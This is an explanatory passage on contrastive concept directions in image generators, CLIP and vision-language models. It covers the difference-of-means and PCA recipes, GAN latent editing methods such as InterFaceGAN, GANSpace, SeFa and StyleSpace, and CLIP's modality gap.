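# Contrastive concept directions in vision, multimodal and diffusion models

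## The contrastive recipe and the models it is applied to

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. A concept direction is a vector in the space of these activations along which one concept, such as "smiling" or "honest", increases. Researchers usually find one by running the network on examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, averaging the activations within each group, and subtracting the second average from the first. They can then use the vector to measure how much of the concept a new activation contains, or add it to activations while the network runs to change the output.

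The method is best known from text-only language models, where Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave it a general form in *Representation Engineering*. Vector arithmetic on images is older. Researchers were editing concepts inside image generators by 2015, and in 2017 Deep Feature Interpolation took attribute directions from the differences between groups of example images. Zou and colleagues cite both. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) trace two lines of work in today's image generators that began separately and later met. One started with directions inside the image models themselves, and the other carried steering over from language models.

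### The recipe

The method starts with a set of contrastive pairs. The two inputs in each pair differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest. For honesty, Zou and colleagues gave a chat model the same statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Between 5 and 128 pairs were typically enough.

Next, run the model on both members of each pair and record the activation at one layer. A language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher also has to choose a token. The default is the last one, because the model computes its next word from there. Write $h_i^+$ for the activation of the positive member of pair $i$ and $h_i^-$ for the negative one. The difference of means over $N$ pairs is

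$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-.$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two expressions are equal, since the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. So the formula needs only two groups, which don't have to be matched in pairs. Matching still helps, because whatever a pair has in common cancels exactly.

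Zou and colleagues list the difference of means as an option but mostly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. With $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ and mean $\bar d$, the first principal component is

$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(w \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\right)^2.$$

PCA does not determine the sign of the direction, since $w$ and $-w$ fit equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by projecting both groups onto $w$ and flipping $w$ if the positive group scores lower on average.

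The vector then has three uses:

- Reading measures the concept in a new activation $h$ by projection: $r = h \cdot v / \|v\|$.
- Steering adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength.
- Projecting out removes whatever lies along the vector: $h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$.

Reading, steering and projecting out give evidence of different strength. An accurate reading shows only that the direction correlates with the concept. Steering tests whether the direction has a causal effect on the output, and projecting the direction out tests whether the network needs it. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works well for reading may work poorly for control.

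### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per activation. The positive examples give (3,1) and (2,2), and the negative ones give (1,1) and (0,0). The means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting the second from the first gives $v = (2,1)$, with length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

A new input produces the activation (1,2). Its dot product with $v$ is $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 = 4$, and dividing by the length of $v$ gives a reading of 1.79. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation to (3,3). Projecting out $v$ instead subtracts $\frac{4}{5}(2,1) = (1.6, 0.8)$ from (1,2) and leaves (−0.6, 1.2), whose reading is zero.

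PCA on the same data misses the shift that the pairs share, because it subtracts the mean first. The two pair differences are (2,0) and (2,2), with mean (2,1). Subtracting the mean leaves (0,−1) and (0,1), so the first principal component is (0,1), the direction in which the differences vary. Im and Li (2025) make the general point in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the mean recovers it and PCA finds no variance. One remedy is to flip the sign of every other difference, as Zou and colleagues do in their formula for behaviours such as honesty. Flipping the second difference here gives (2,0) and (−2,−2), with mean (0,−1). Subtracting that mean leaves (2,1) and (−2,−1), and PCA returns the direction of $v$.

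Neither the difference of means nor PCA is consistently better. Im and Li prove that the difference of means minimises the expected squared distance $\|h^+ - h^- - v\|^2$ between a shifted negative and its positive partner. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, it also beat PCA and a trained classifier on all seven behaviours. For refusal, it reached 90% accuracy, against 64% for PCA on the differences and 80% for the classifier. Their PCA formula has no sign flip, which may partly explain why it did so badly. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that PCA did better when the two methods were matched for the size of the change they made. PCA switched a small Qwen model from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, against 11.2% for the difference of means. Im and Li's theorem is about distances between activations, and a smaller distance does not guarantee the wanted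 output.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The contrastive recipe assumes that the model encodes the concept as a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode many concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

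For vision models, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linearly separable concepts from directional ones, a difference that matters for steering. A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides examples with it from examples without it. It is directional only if changing the concept, and nothing else, always moves the activation along the same fixed vector, by a larger or smaller amount. Separability is the weaker property. In the toy example, the vertical line at 1.5 separates positives from negatives perfectly, but the pair differences (2,0) and (2,2) lie 45 degrees apart, so no single direction leads from each negative to its paired positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would score 100% there, but that score does not measure how well steering works. Butt and colleagues report that many visual attributes do deviate from a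 straight line.

### How the models turn input into output

**Generative adversarial networks (GANs).** A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image in one pass, layer by layer. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The space of input vectors is the generator's latent space. StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, first maps the random vector to a second latent vector that controls the style of each layer, so users can edit either vector or the activations deeper in the generator. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an interface for editing by example, defines the edit as $z_{\text{new}} = z_0 + \alpha(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})$. This is the steering formula with latent vectors in place of activations.

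**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. In flow matching, a recent version, the noisy image at noise level $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, a blend of the clean image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$. The network predicts a velocity, which determines which way the sampler moves $x_t$ as $t$ falls from 1 to 0. Most current systems do this in a compressed latent space, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels. Text encoders convert the prompt into vectors that condition every step.

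Earlier diffusion models use a U-Net, a convolutional network with a narrow middle. The activations at that narrow point across all denoising steps are called h-space. Newer models use a diffusion transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. FLUX.1, for example, has 19 blocks with separate streams for image and text, followed by 38 with a single stream. Researchers can add a vector to the starting noise, the encoded prompt, h-space or the output of any transformer block. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) steers block outputs, adding the same vector to every token of a stream.

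With guidance, the same steering vector can have a weak or strong effect depending on which pass it is applied to. Many models run twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combine the velocities as $v_\varnothing + w(v_c - v_\varnothing)$, where $w$ is the guidance scale (the two $v$'s here are velocities, not concept directions). If steering changes both velocities equally, the combined velocity changes by the same amount, but if it changes only the prompted one, guidance multiplies the change by $w$.

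**CLIP.** CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption receive vectors that point in similar directions. The standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP does not generate images or text itself, so a researcher who adds a direction to its final vectors uses the result for search or passes it to a generator. Researchers can also work on the layers inside either encoder. Zou and colleagues applied their recipe to CLIP using drawings of a cartoon character. They used 512 images to compute a direction from a neutral face to each of six emotions, and tested the directions on 128. At the best of twelve layers, accuracy ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2% for happiness.

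**Vision-language models** take images and text and answer in text. In the common design, a vision encoder, often from CLIP or a related model, divides the image into square patches and computes one vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors into image tokens in the format the language model uses. The language model then processes the image and question tokens as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time. A direction can be applied inside the vision encoder, to the image tokens as they enter the language model, or at any later layer to the image, question or answer tokens. A shift in the vision encoder alters the visual information that the language model receives, whereas a shift on the answer tokens alone can change the wording without changing the representation of the image.

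All of these designs use separate components, at least partly, to handle pictures and words. A unified multimodal model generates both. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies models that produce text and image tokens in one stream with one set of weights, so a vector found on one kind of token can be applied directly to the other.

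### What changes outside text

Contrastive pairs are easy to make in text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues filled in a template to get "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in a single word. Photographs that differ only in the smile are very rare, because the pose, the light and the rest of the face change too. So they generated a neutral picture and instructed an image-editing model to make a happy copy and a sad copy, preserving everything else. They made 100 pairs per concept and checked them all by eye. Fewer than 5% of the edits failed, though size, distance and left–right position needed different editing models from the rest.

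Text-to-image models make contrastive pairs easier to obtain, because they can generate both images from the same starting noise with one phrase of the prompt changed. Butt and colleagues use this method to generate the same scene with straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. However, the images then differ in everything the model associates with the changed phrase. Ordinary photo collections have this problem to a greater degree. If the people wearing glasses are older on average, the difference of means points towards both glasses and age, and steering with it adds both. This mixing is usually called entanglement.

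A picture has no equivalent of a sentence's last token, so researchers must choose which activations to record. At a resolution of 1024 by 1024, FLUX.1 works on 4,096 patches, each with an activation of 3,072 numbers. The version that takes 50 denoising steps recomputes these activations at each step, so one layer yields about 205,000 activations for a single picture. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, whose models have no denoising steps, average over all image tokens. This method is simple but dilutes local concepts. A change confined to 40 of 4,096 patches shrinks about a hundredfold in the average, and unrelated differences elsewhere in the picture have correspondingly more influence.

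The denoising steps also differ, since early ones settle the layout and late ones the fine detail. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) found activations from ordinary generation too noisy and too dependent on the step, so they used an add-on that lets the model predict the finished image in one pass. Meral and colleagues instead keep one set of vectors for the early half of the steps and another for the late half, though a single set did nearly as well in their setting.

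Finally, someone or something has to look at the pictures. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues show a multimodal model the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and ask which has more of the concept. Its verdicts agree reasonably well with those of human raters (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.62). Most work on image generators also reports some of these automatic measures:

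| Measure | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Cosine similarity between the CLIP vector of a picture and that of a prompt or another picture | Higher |
| Directional CLIP | Cosine similarity between the change in the picture's CLIP vector and the change in the text's | Higher |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between two sets of pictures, from the means and covariances of their features in an image classifier | Lower |
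| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Perceptual distance between two pictures, from differences in a network's internal features | Lower |

Directional CLIP is itself a contrast, since it compares the difference between two images with the difference between two descriptions. Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced it in *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) as a training signal for image generators. The score is $\cos(\phi(I_\alpha) - \phi(I_0),\; t_1 - t_0)$, where $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder, $I_0$ and $I_\alpha$ are the images before and after steering, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the CLIP vectors of the source and target descriptions. Scores tend to be small. On FLUX.1, Butt and colleagues report averages of about 0.05 to 0.17 for attributes within the range they fitted, so a score of 0.15 does not indicate failure.

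A vector that does nothing gets a perfect LPIPS score of 0, so LPIPS is informative only alongside a measure of whether the attribute changed. These scores also all depend on the strength $\alpha$. Butt and colleagues choose $\alpha$ for each attribute on separate calibration images, taking the value that gives the best match between image and prompt, as scored by a CLIP-like model. Comparing methods at one fixed $\alpha$ would partly measure the length of each method's vector.

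## Attribute directions in GAN latent spaces

Editing images by subtracting one group of examples from another began with GANs. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the main image generators, but many of the techniques researchers use on diffusion models, and many of the problems, first appeared in GANs between 2015 and 2021.

### Averaged vectors in DCGAN

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. They trained one version on about 350,000 face crops from the web, without labels for glasses, smiles or anything else. They then borrowed a test from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a tutorial, spells out the version with glasses:

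$$z_{\text{man, glasses}} - z_{\text{man, no glasses}} + z_{\text{woman, no glasses}} \;\rightarrow\; \text{woman with glasses}$$

The first two terms form a contrastive direction, and the third is the starting point for an edit with steering strength 1.

Radford and colleagues found that latent arithmetic gave unstable results with one vector per term but consistent results with the average of three. A latent vector determines the whole picture, so the difference between two single vectors also contains every difference in pose, lighting, hair and background. If those unrelated differences are independent, averaging three examples cuts their standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, of its original value, while the shared attribute stays at full size. This reduction is modest, and Radford and colleagues show pictures rather than a success rate. As a control, they applied the same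 arithmetic to pixels and got a noisy overlap of misaligned faces, so the latent arithmetic does more than blend photographs.

They also averaged the latent vectors of four faces looking left and four looking right, and used the difference as a "turn" vector. Adding multiples of it to the latent vectors of random faces gradually rotated the faces. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic for smiles and hair colour on Progressive GAN, a later generator that produces sharper images.

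### InterFaceGAN's boundary method

DCGAN's directions came from a handful of pictures that someone had picked by eye. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced the picking with a classifier and a very large sample. Their method, InterFaceGAN, has five steps:

1. Sample 500,000 latent vectors and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a network trained on labelled celebrity photographs.
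3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The classifier is unreliable on the rest, such as middle-aged faces when the attribute is age.
4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of these latent vectors, each of which has 512 numbers. An SVM looks for the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. The other 30% serve as a test.
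5. Take the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to the boundary as the concept direction, and steer latent vectors along it.

In this setting, the SVM and the difference of means estimate the same direction. The generator's inputs come from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, and InterFaceGAN assumes that the attribute score is proportional to $n \cdot z$. If so, the means of the high-scoring and low-scoring inputs differ only along $n$.

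On Progressive GAN the boundaries classified latent vectors with these accuracies:

| Test set | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 other samples | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because it includes only faces on which the classifier was confident. In the second row, which includes the ambiguous faces, the figure for age falls to 75.3%. The figure for eyeglasses is hard to interpret because glasses are rare in this generator's output. Shen and colleagues give that rarity as a reason for sampling 500,000 faces, and a rule that always answered "no glasses" could well score as high as 80%.

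They also used the directions to edit faces. Moving along $n$ changed each attribute gradually, although the SVM was trained only on the two extremes. The edits even produced profile views and glasses, which were scarce in the training photographs. They then labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, trained another SVM on them, and got a "quality" direction that repaired some visible defects.

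The edits have a limited range. For a unit vector $n$ and Gaussian inputs, $n \cdot z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one latent vector in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Faces edited past that distance no longer looked like the same person.

Editing one attribute also changed others. Ageing a face could make it more male, which Shen and colleagues countered by projecting one attribute's direction out of another's. In *Enjoy Your Editing*, Zhuang, Koyejo and Schwing (2021) tested InterFaceGAN on faces and outdoor scenes and found that it often altered the identity of the person or place. In one comparison, ageing a face added glasses. Zhuang and colleagues got fewer unwanted changes by training the directions for all attributes together and, in some hard cases, by letting the direction depend on the image.

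### From the input space to StyleGAN's intermediate space

StyleGAN draws a random vector $z$ from its input space, Z, and maps it to a second latent vector, $w$, in an intermediate space, W, which Progressive GAN lacks. Vectors in Z must follow a Gaussian distribution regardless of the training photographs, but the distribution of vectors in W can adapt to them. Shen and colleagues found that W gave better results than Z, especially for large edits.

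In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured the difference in StyleGAN2 and also tested a third space, S. Each layer of the generator converts $w$ into style parameters, one for each channel (a feature map that the layer computes), and the parameters from all layers together form S. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, scored them with 40 attribute classifiers, and kept the clearest examples of the 31 attributes that were common enough. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the vectors in each space.

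| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, input | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W, intermediate | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S, style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Disentanglement is high when each coordinate captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute is captured by at most one coordinate. Informativeness is how accurately the attributes can be predicted from the coordinates.

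The first two scores are somewhat unfair to Z because they test single coordinates. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *GANSpace* that the coordinate axes of Z are no different from random directions, because its Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. A clean direction could still run diagonally across the axes. The rise in informativeness from 0.72 to 0.97 is better evidence that attributes are easier to read in W.

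### Directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find directions only for attributes that already have a classifier. Three methods from 2020 each produce candidate directions without labels, but a person then has to look at the edited images and decide what each direction does.

**GANSpace** applies PCA to random samples. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues drew a million latent vectors, converted them to W, and computed the directions in which the converted vectors varied most. This took about two minutes on a desktop computer. BigGAN, which generates pictures in 1,000 categories, has no W, so they ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer and used linear regression to find the input direction that best matched each component.

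In StyleGAN2, the first 100 of the 512 components captured 85% of the variance and nearly all the visible detail of a face. Only the first 20 or so changed viewpoint and layout. Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components for pictures of cats and randomised the rest, which kept the pose but changed the cat's appearance. As a control, they fixed eight random directions instead, and almost everything could still change.

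A component that captures a lot of variance may not match a single concept. For faces, the second component mixed head rotation with gender. Applying it to only the first three layers of the generator gave a fairly pure rotation, so the user has to choose a range of layers as well as a name. The name may fit only some images. An edit labelled "wrinkles" aged adults but barely changed a child's face, and makeup edits had little or no effect on men. In BigGAN, a direction that made pictures bluer could mean winter for one category and night for another.

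**SeFa**, short for semantic factorization, needs no samples at all. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the generator's first step, which is usually linear: $y = Az + b$. Moving the input by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, whatever $z$ was. So they look for the unit vectors that this step amplifies most:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1} \|An\|^2.$$

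Setting the derivative of $\|An\|^2 - \lambda(\|n\|^2 - 1)$ to zero gives $A^\top A n = \lambda n$. The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, ranked from largest eigenvalue to smallest. For StyleGAN, $A$ stacks the matrices that convert $w$ to style parameters in the layers the user wants to study. The calculation takes less than a second.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on sampled vectors. In a generator with Gaussian inputs and a linear first layer, the two methods give the same directions if GANSpace uses that layer. They differ on StyleGAN, where Shen and Zhou found that 59% of users' judgements favoured SeFa and 41% favoured GANSpace.

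Because SeFa searches by size, it misses attributes that change little in the first step. To compare it with InterFaceGAN, Shen and Zhou edited 2,000 faces along each direction and measured the change in a classifier's scores. For pose, the change was 0.51 with SeFa and 0.53 with InterFaceGAN. But SeFa found no separate direction for glasses. Its nearest candidate raised the glasses score by 0.09, the age score by 0.46 and the gender score by 0.55, the same changes as its gender direction produced. InterFaceGAN, which uses labels, did better, but its glasses direction still raised the gender score (by 0.37) more than the glasses score (by 0.24). However, SeFa found directions for hairstyle and brightness, for which classifiers are hard to get.

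**Voynov and Babenko's method** trains the directions to be easy to tell apart. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, keep the generator fixed and store the candidate directions as columns of a matrix $A$. At each training step they pick a random latent vector $z$, a column $k$ and a shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6. They generate one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon A_k$. A second network, the reconstructor, sees only the two images and has to predict $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts both the reconstructor and the directions to minimise

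$$L = L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|,$$

where $\hat k$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ are the predictions and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. If two directions both changed pose and colour, the reconstructor would confuse them, so training pushes them apart. The term in $\varepsilon$ discourages directions that turn every image into the same picture. The columns need not be at right angles, which is why *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose this method over others that require it.

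People may be unable to interpret directions that a network can tell apart. Eleven assessors judged whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. For handwritten digits, 47% of judgements of learned directions were positive, compared with 6% for random directions. For celebrity faces, the figures were 30% and 29%, even though the reconstructor, the network that tells directions apart, was 90% accurate on learned directions and 60% on random ones. For BigGAN, learned directions scored 69% and the coordinate axes 66%. Learning many directions at once also tended to produce duplicates.

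The search did find directions that nobody had thought to label. One BigGAN direction turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for a network that separates objects from their backgrounds, with competitive results on real photographs. Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, later searched the generator's weights instead of its latent vectors. They found directions that change nose length and wheel size, and they report that no change to the latent vector can produce these edits. They still inspected the 64 candidates by hand, though this took only a few minutes.

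Directions can instead be named with a classifier. Zhuang and colleagues used one to select which of Voynov and Babenko's directions best matched known attributes. But this requires labels again, and it can't be used to name effects outside the classifier's list of attributes.

### Single channels in StyleSpace

These methods usually change many of the generator's channels at once. Wu and colleagues showed that changing one channel is enough for many attributes. They found the channel by taking a difference of means, using the average of all generated faces instead of a negative group, so the user doesn't have to collect examples of, say, every hair colour other than blond.

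For each positive example they subtract the population mean from every style parameter and divide by the population's standard deviation. They then rank channel $u$ by

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u},$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of these normalised differences over the positive examples. Dividing by $\sigma_u$ filters out attributes that only sometimes accompany the target. Suppose that all the grey-haired examples score about 3 on one channel, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its rank is 6. Some of them also wear glasses, so a glasses channel might average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a rank of only 0.5. An ordinary difference of means would keep both.

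With 1,000 positive examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues found a controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and the top-ranked channel was correct for 14 of these. As few as 20 examples could be enough when the search covered only channels that act on the relevant part of the face. For smiles, sideburns and grey hair, a correct channel was then among the top five more than 92% of the time.

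StyleSpace Analysis compared its single-channel edits with those of GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on gender, grey hair and lipstick, three attributes that all the methods can control. For the same change in the target attribute, the single-channel edits changed other attributes least. It found no single channel for ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", which involve several parts of the face. The approach therefore works for local features but fails on age, one of the attributes that most needs disentangling. StyleCLIP later replaced the example images with a text description.

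### Editing real photographs

A GAN has no built-in way to take a photograph as input. To edit a photograph, the user first has to find a latent vector from which the generator reproduces it, which is called inversion. One approach is to adjust a latent vector over many steps until the generated image matches the photograph. Another is to train an encoder, a network that predicts the latent vector from the image in one pass.

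Both worked poorly on Progressive GAN in Shen and colleagues' tests. Given a photograph of an East Asian person, the generator tended to produce a Western face, which they attribute to differences between the training and test images. StyleGAN did much better once they optimised a separate $w$ for every layer.

In normal use, all 18 layers of a large StyleGAN2 receive the same 512 numbers. Giving each layer its own $w$ raises the count to 9,216, and optimising the style parameters directly gives 9,088. Wu and colleagues found that style parameters reproduced the photograph best, followed by a separate $w$ per layer and then a single $w$. The order was reversed for how natural later edits looked.

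This probably happens because the generator learned to make realistic images only from the latent vectors that occur in normal use. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers freely, and only has to match pixels, can reach a vector that never occurs in normal use but still reproduces the photograph. Nothing in training makes the surrounding vectors produce realistic faces, and the concept direction comes from ordinary samples, so it may have a different effect there. The reconstruction then looks perfect at $\alpha = 0$ but becomes distorted as soon as the edit begins.

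As a compromise, Wu and colleagues used an encoder for the initial estimate, which tends to fall closer to the normal region, and then optimised for only 50 steps instead of a few thousand. This removed most of the encoder's blur and still allowed edits without visible artefacts.

Inversion also lets researchers compute directions from real photographs. Parihar, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is There in Latent Space*, cut a feature such as a smile or glasses out of one portrait and paste it onto another. They invert the face with and without the feature and subtract the latent vectors. The pasted faces look crude, but the encoder maps them to latent vectors that produce natural ones. Ten pairs per attribute were enough. To combine the ten differences, they scale each to length 1 and find the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_k (d_k \cdot v)^2$. This is PCA without subtracting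 the mean, so it keeps the shift that all the pairs share. They preferred it to the plain average because it was less sensitive to a few bad pairs.

### Why aligned faces flatter these methods

Most of these results come from portraits cropped and rotated so that the eyes fall in the same place. The mouth is then always in roughly the same position, and a smile changes the same part of every picture. This makes it easier to edit an attribute with a fixed latent shift than it would be in pictures of dogs, which may be anywhere in the frame and face any direction.

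Alignment also keeps some attributes from varying. Härkönen and colleagues found no direction that moved the face sideways in StyleGAN2, because no training face was off-centre. In BigGAN, which was trained on ordinary photographs, the first component moved the object. A direction for smiling cannot become entangled with position if position never varies. The cut-and-paste method of Parihar and colleagues depends on alignment more directly, because a smile from one portrait has to land on the mouth of another.

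Outside portraits, edits are more likely to change several things at once. GANSpace edits that made a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Wu and colleagues found that 31% of StyleGAN2's channels acted consistently on one region for faces, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. Those generators also differ in resolution and subject, so alignment may explain only part of the gap. Strict alignment cannot be essential, because the DCGAN faces came straight from a face detector and vector arithmetic still worked. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*, attribute some of the mixing to GANSpace's method. When GANSpace applies PCA to a layer's activations, it flattens the grid of positions and channels into a single list. They analysed height, width and channels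 separately, and found that this better separated changes of style from changes of geometry.

### Current use

GAN directions are still used where speed matters more than range. PolyGandr, a 2026 interface by Li and colleagues, lays out 20,000 StyleGAN2 faces on a two-dimensional map. To build an age direction, the user places one marker over a region of older faces and another over younger ones. The system takes a weighted average of the latent vectors near each marker and subtracts one average from the other, much as Radford and colleagues did with averages of three faces.

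Entanglement was a problem here too. The age direction worked on a man and a woman, but when pushed far enough it turned the woman into a man. Li and colleagues fixed this by hand, adjusting the mix of younger faces until the edited face stayed female. They showed this on a few examples and did not measure how often it succeeds.

The same interface needs an extra step for Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model. Averages of its finished latent images are blurred, so the system adds noise to them and denoises them again. StyleGAN2 responds almost in real time, but a series of edits along one direction in Stable Diffusion XL takes several seconds.

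## Concept directions in CLIP's shared image and text space

CLIP gives pictures and captions vectors in the same space, so a researcher can subtract one caption's vector from another's and use the difference as a concept direction for pictures. This doesn't require collecting any pictures of the concept, whereas a direction in a GAN's latent space is labeled using example pictures, a classifier or a person who looks at the edits.

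### How training brings pictures and captions together

CLIP's two encoders scale every vector to length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere and the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, in batches of $N$ pairs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the loss for matching pictures to captions as

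$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_i\cdot t_j/\tau)},$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of picture $i$, $t_i$ is the vector of its caption, and $\tau$ is a learned temperature that ends up at 1/100. A second loss matches captions to pictures, and training minimises the average of the two. The loss falls when a picture moves closer to its own caption or further from the other captions in the batch.

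The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. For any two captions, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(t_1 \mid x)}{P(t_0 \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{x\cdot(t_1 - t_0)}{\tau}\right).$$

So the difference between two caption embeddings is already a reading direction for pictures. Its dot product with a picture's embedding determines which caption fits better, and CLIP was trained to make this comparison. Even small dot products matter because, with $\tau = 1/100$, a value of 0.02 makes one caption about 7.4 times as probable as the other.

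### Ranking pictures by a caption contrast

To rank pictures by how old the person in them looks, take

$$v = t(\text{“a photo of an old person”}) - t(\text{“a photo of a person”})$$

and sort the pictures by $x \cdot v$. Suppose a sharp portrait of a young man has a similarity of 0.25 to the "old person" caption and 0.27 to the neutral one. A dim picture of an elderly woman in a crowded market scores 0.23 and 0.20. The "old person" caption alone would put the young man first, because his picture is a better match for "a photo of a person". The contrast gives him −0.02 and her +0.03, which reverses the order.

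The wording of the captions adds some noise. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reduces it by inserting each description into 80 templates, such as "a bad photo of a …" and "a painting of a …", and averaging the vectors before subtracting. This is a difference of means with captions as the examples. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) uses a single pair, subtracting the vector for "a face" from the vector for "a face with Eyeglasses".

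The choice of negative caption also matters. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) found that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space, so subtracting "a photo of a young person" would change the direction of $v$, not just its length.

### The modality gap

Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together, but a gap remains between them. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 captioned photographs and subtracted the average caption vector from the average picture vector. The difference, which they call the modality gap, had a length of 0.82, on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. Pictures and captions each fill only a narrow cone of the space. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two pictures, even unrelated ones, and 0.51 between two captions.

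Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoders' starting weights. Randomly initialised encoders already produce vectors in narrow cones that point in different directions, and training keeps the cones apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested whether different starting points are necessary. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on pictures of handwritten digits, with no text. At low temperatures, the two sets of vectors still separated almost immediately. They argue that the loss causes the separation, because moving all pictures away from all captions can lower it, as can matching pictures to their captions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and flawed training data.

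For concept directions, the shape of the gap matters more than its cause. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) measured the gap in 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, using CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google. In each combination, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the two averages.

### Why a constant offset cancels

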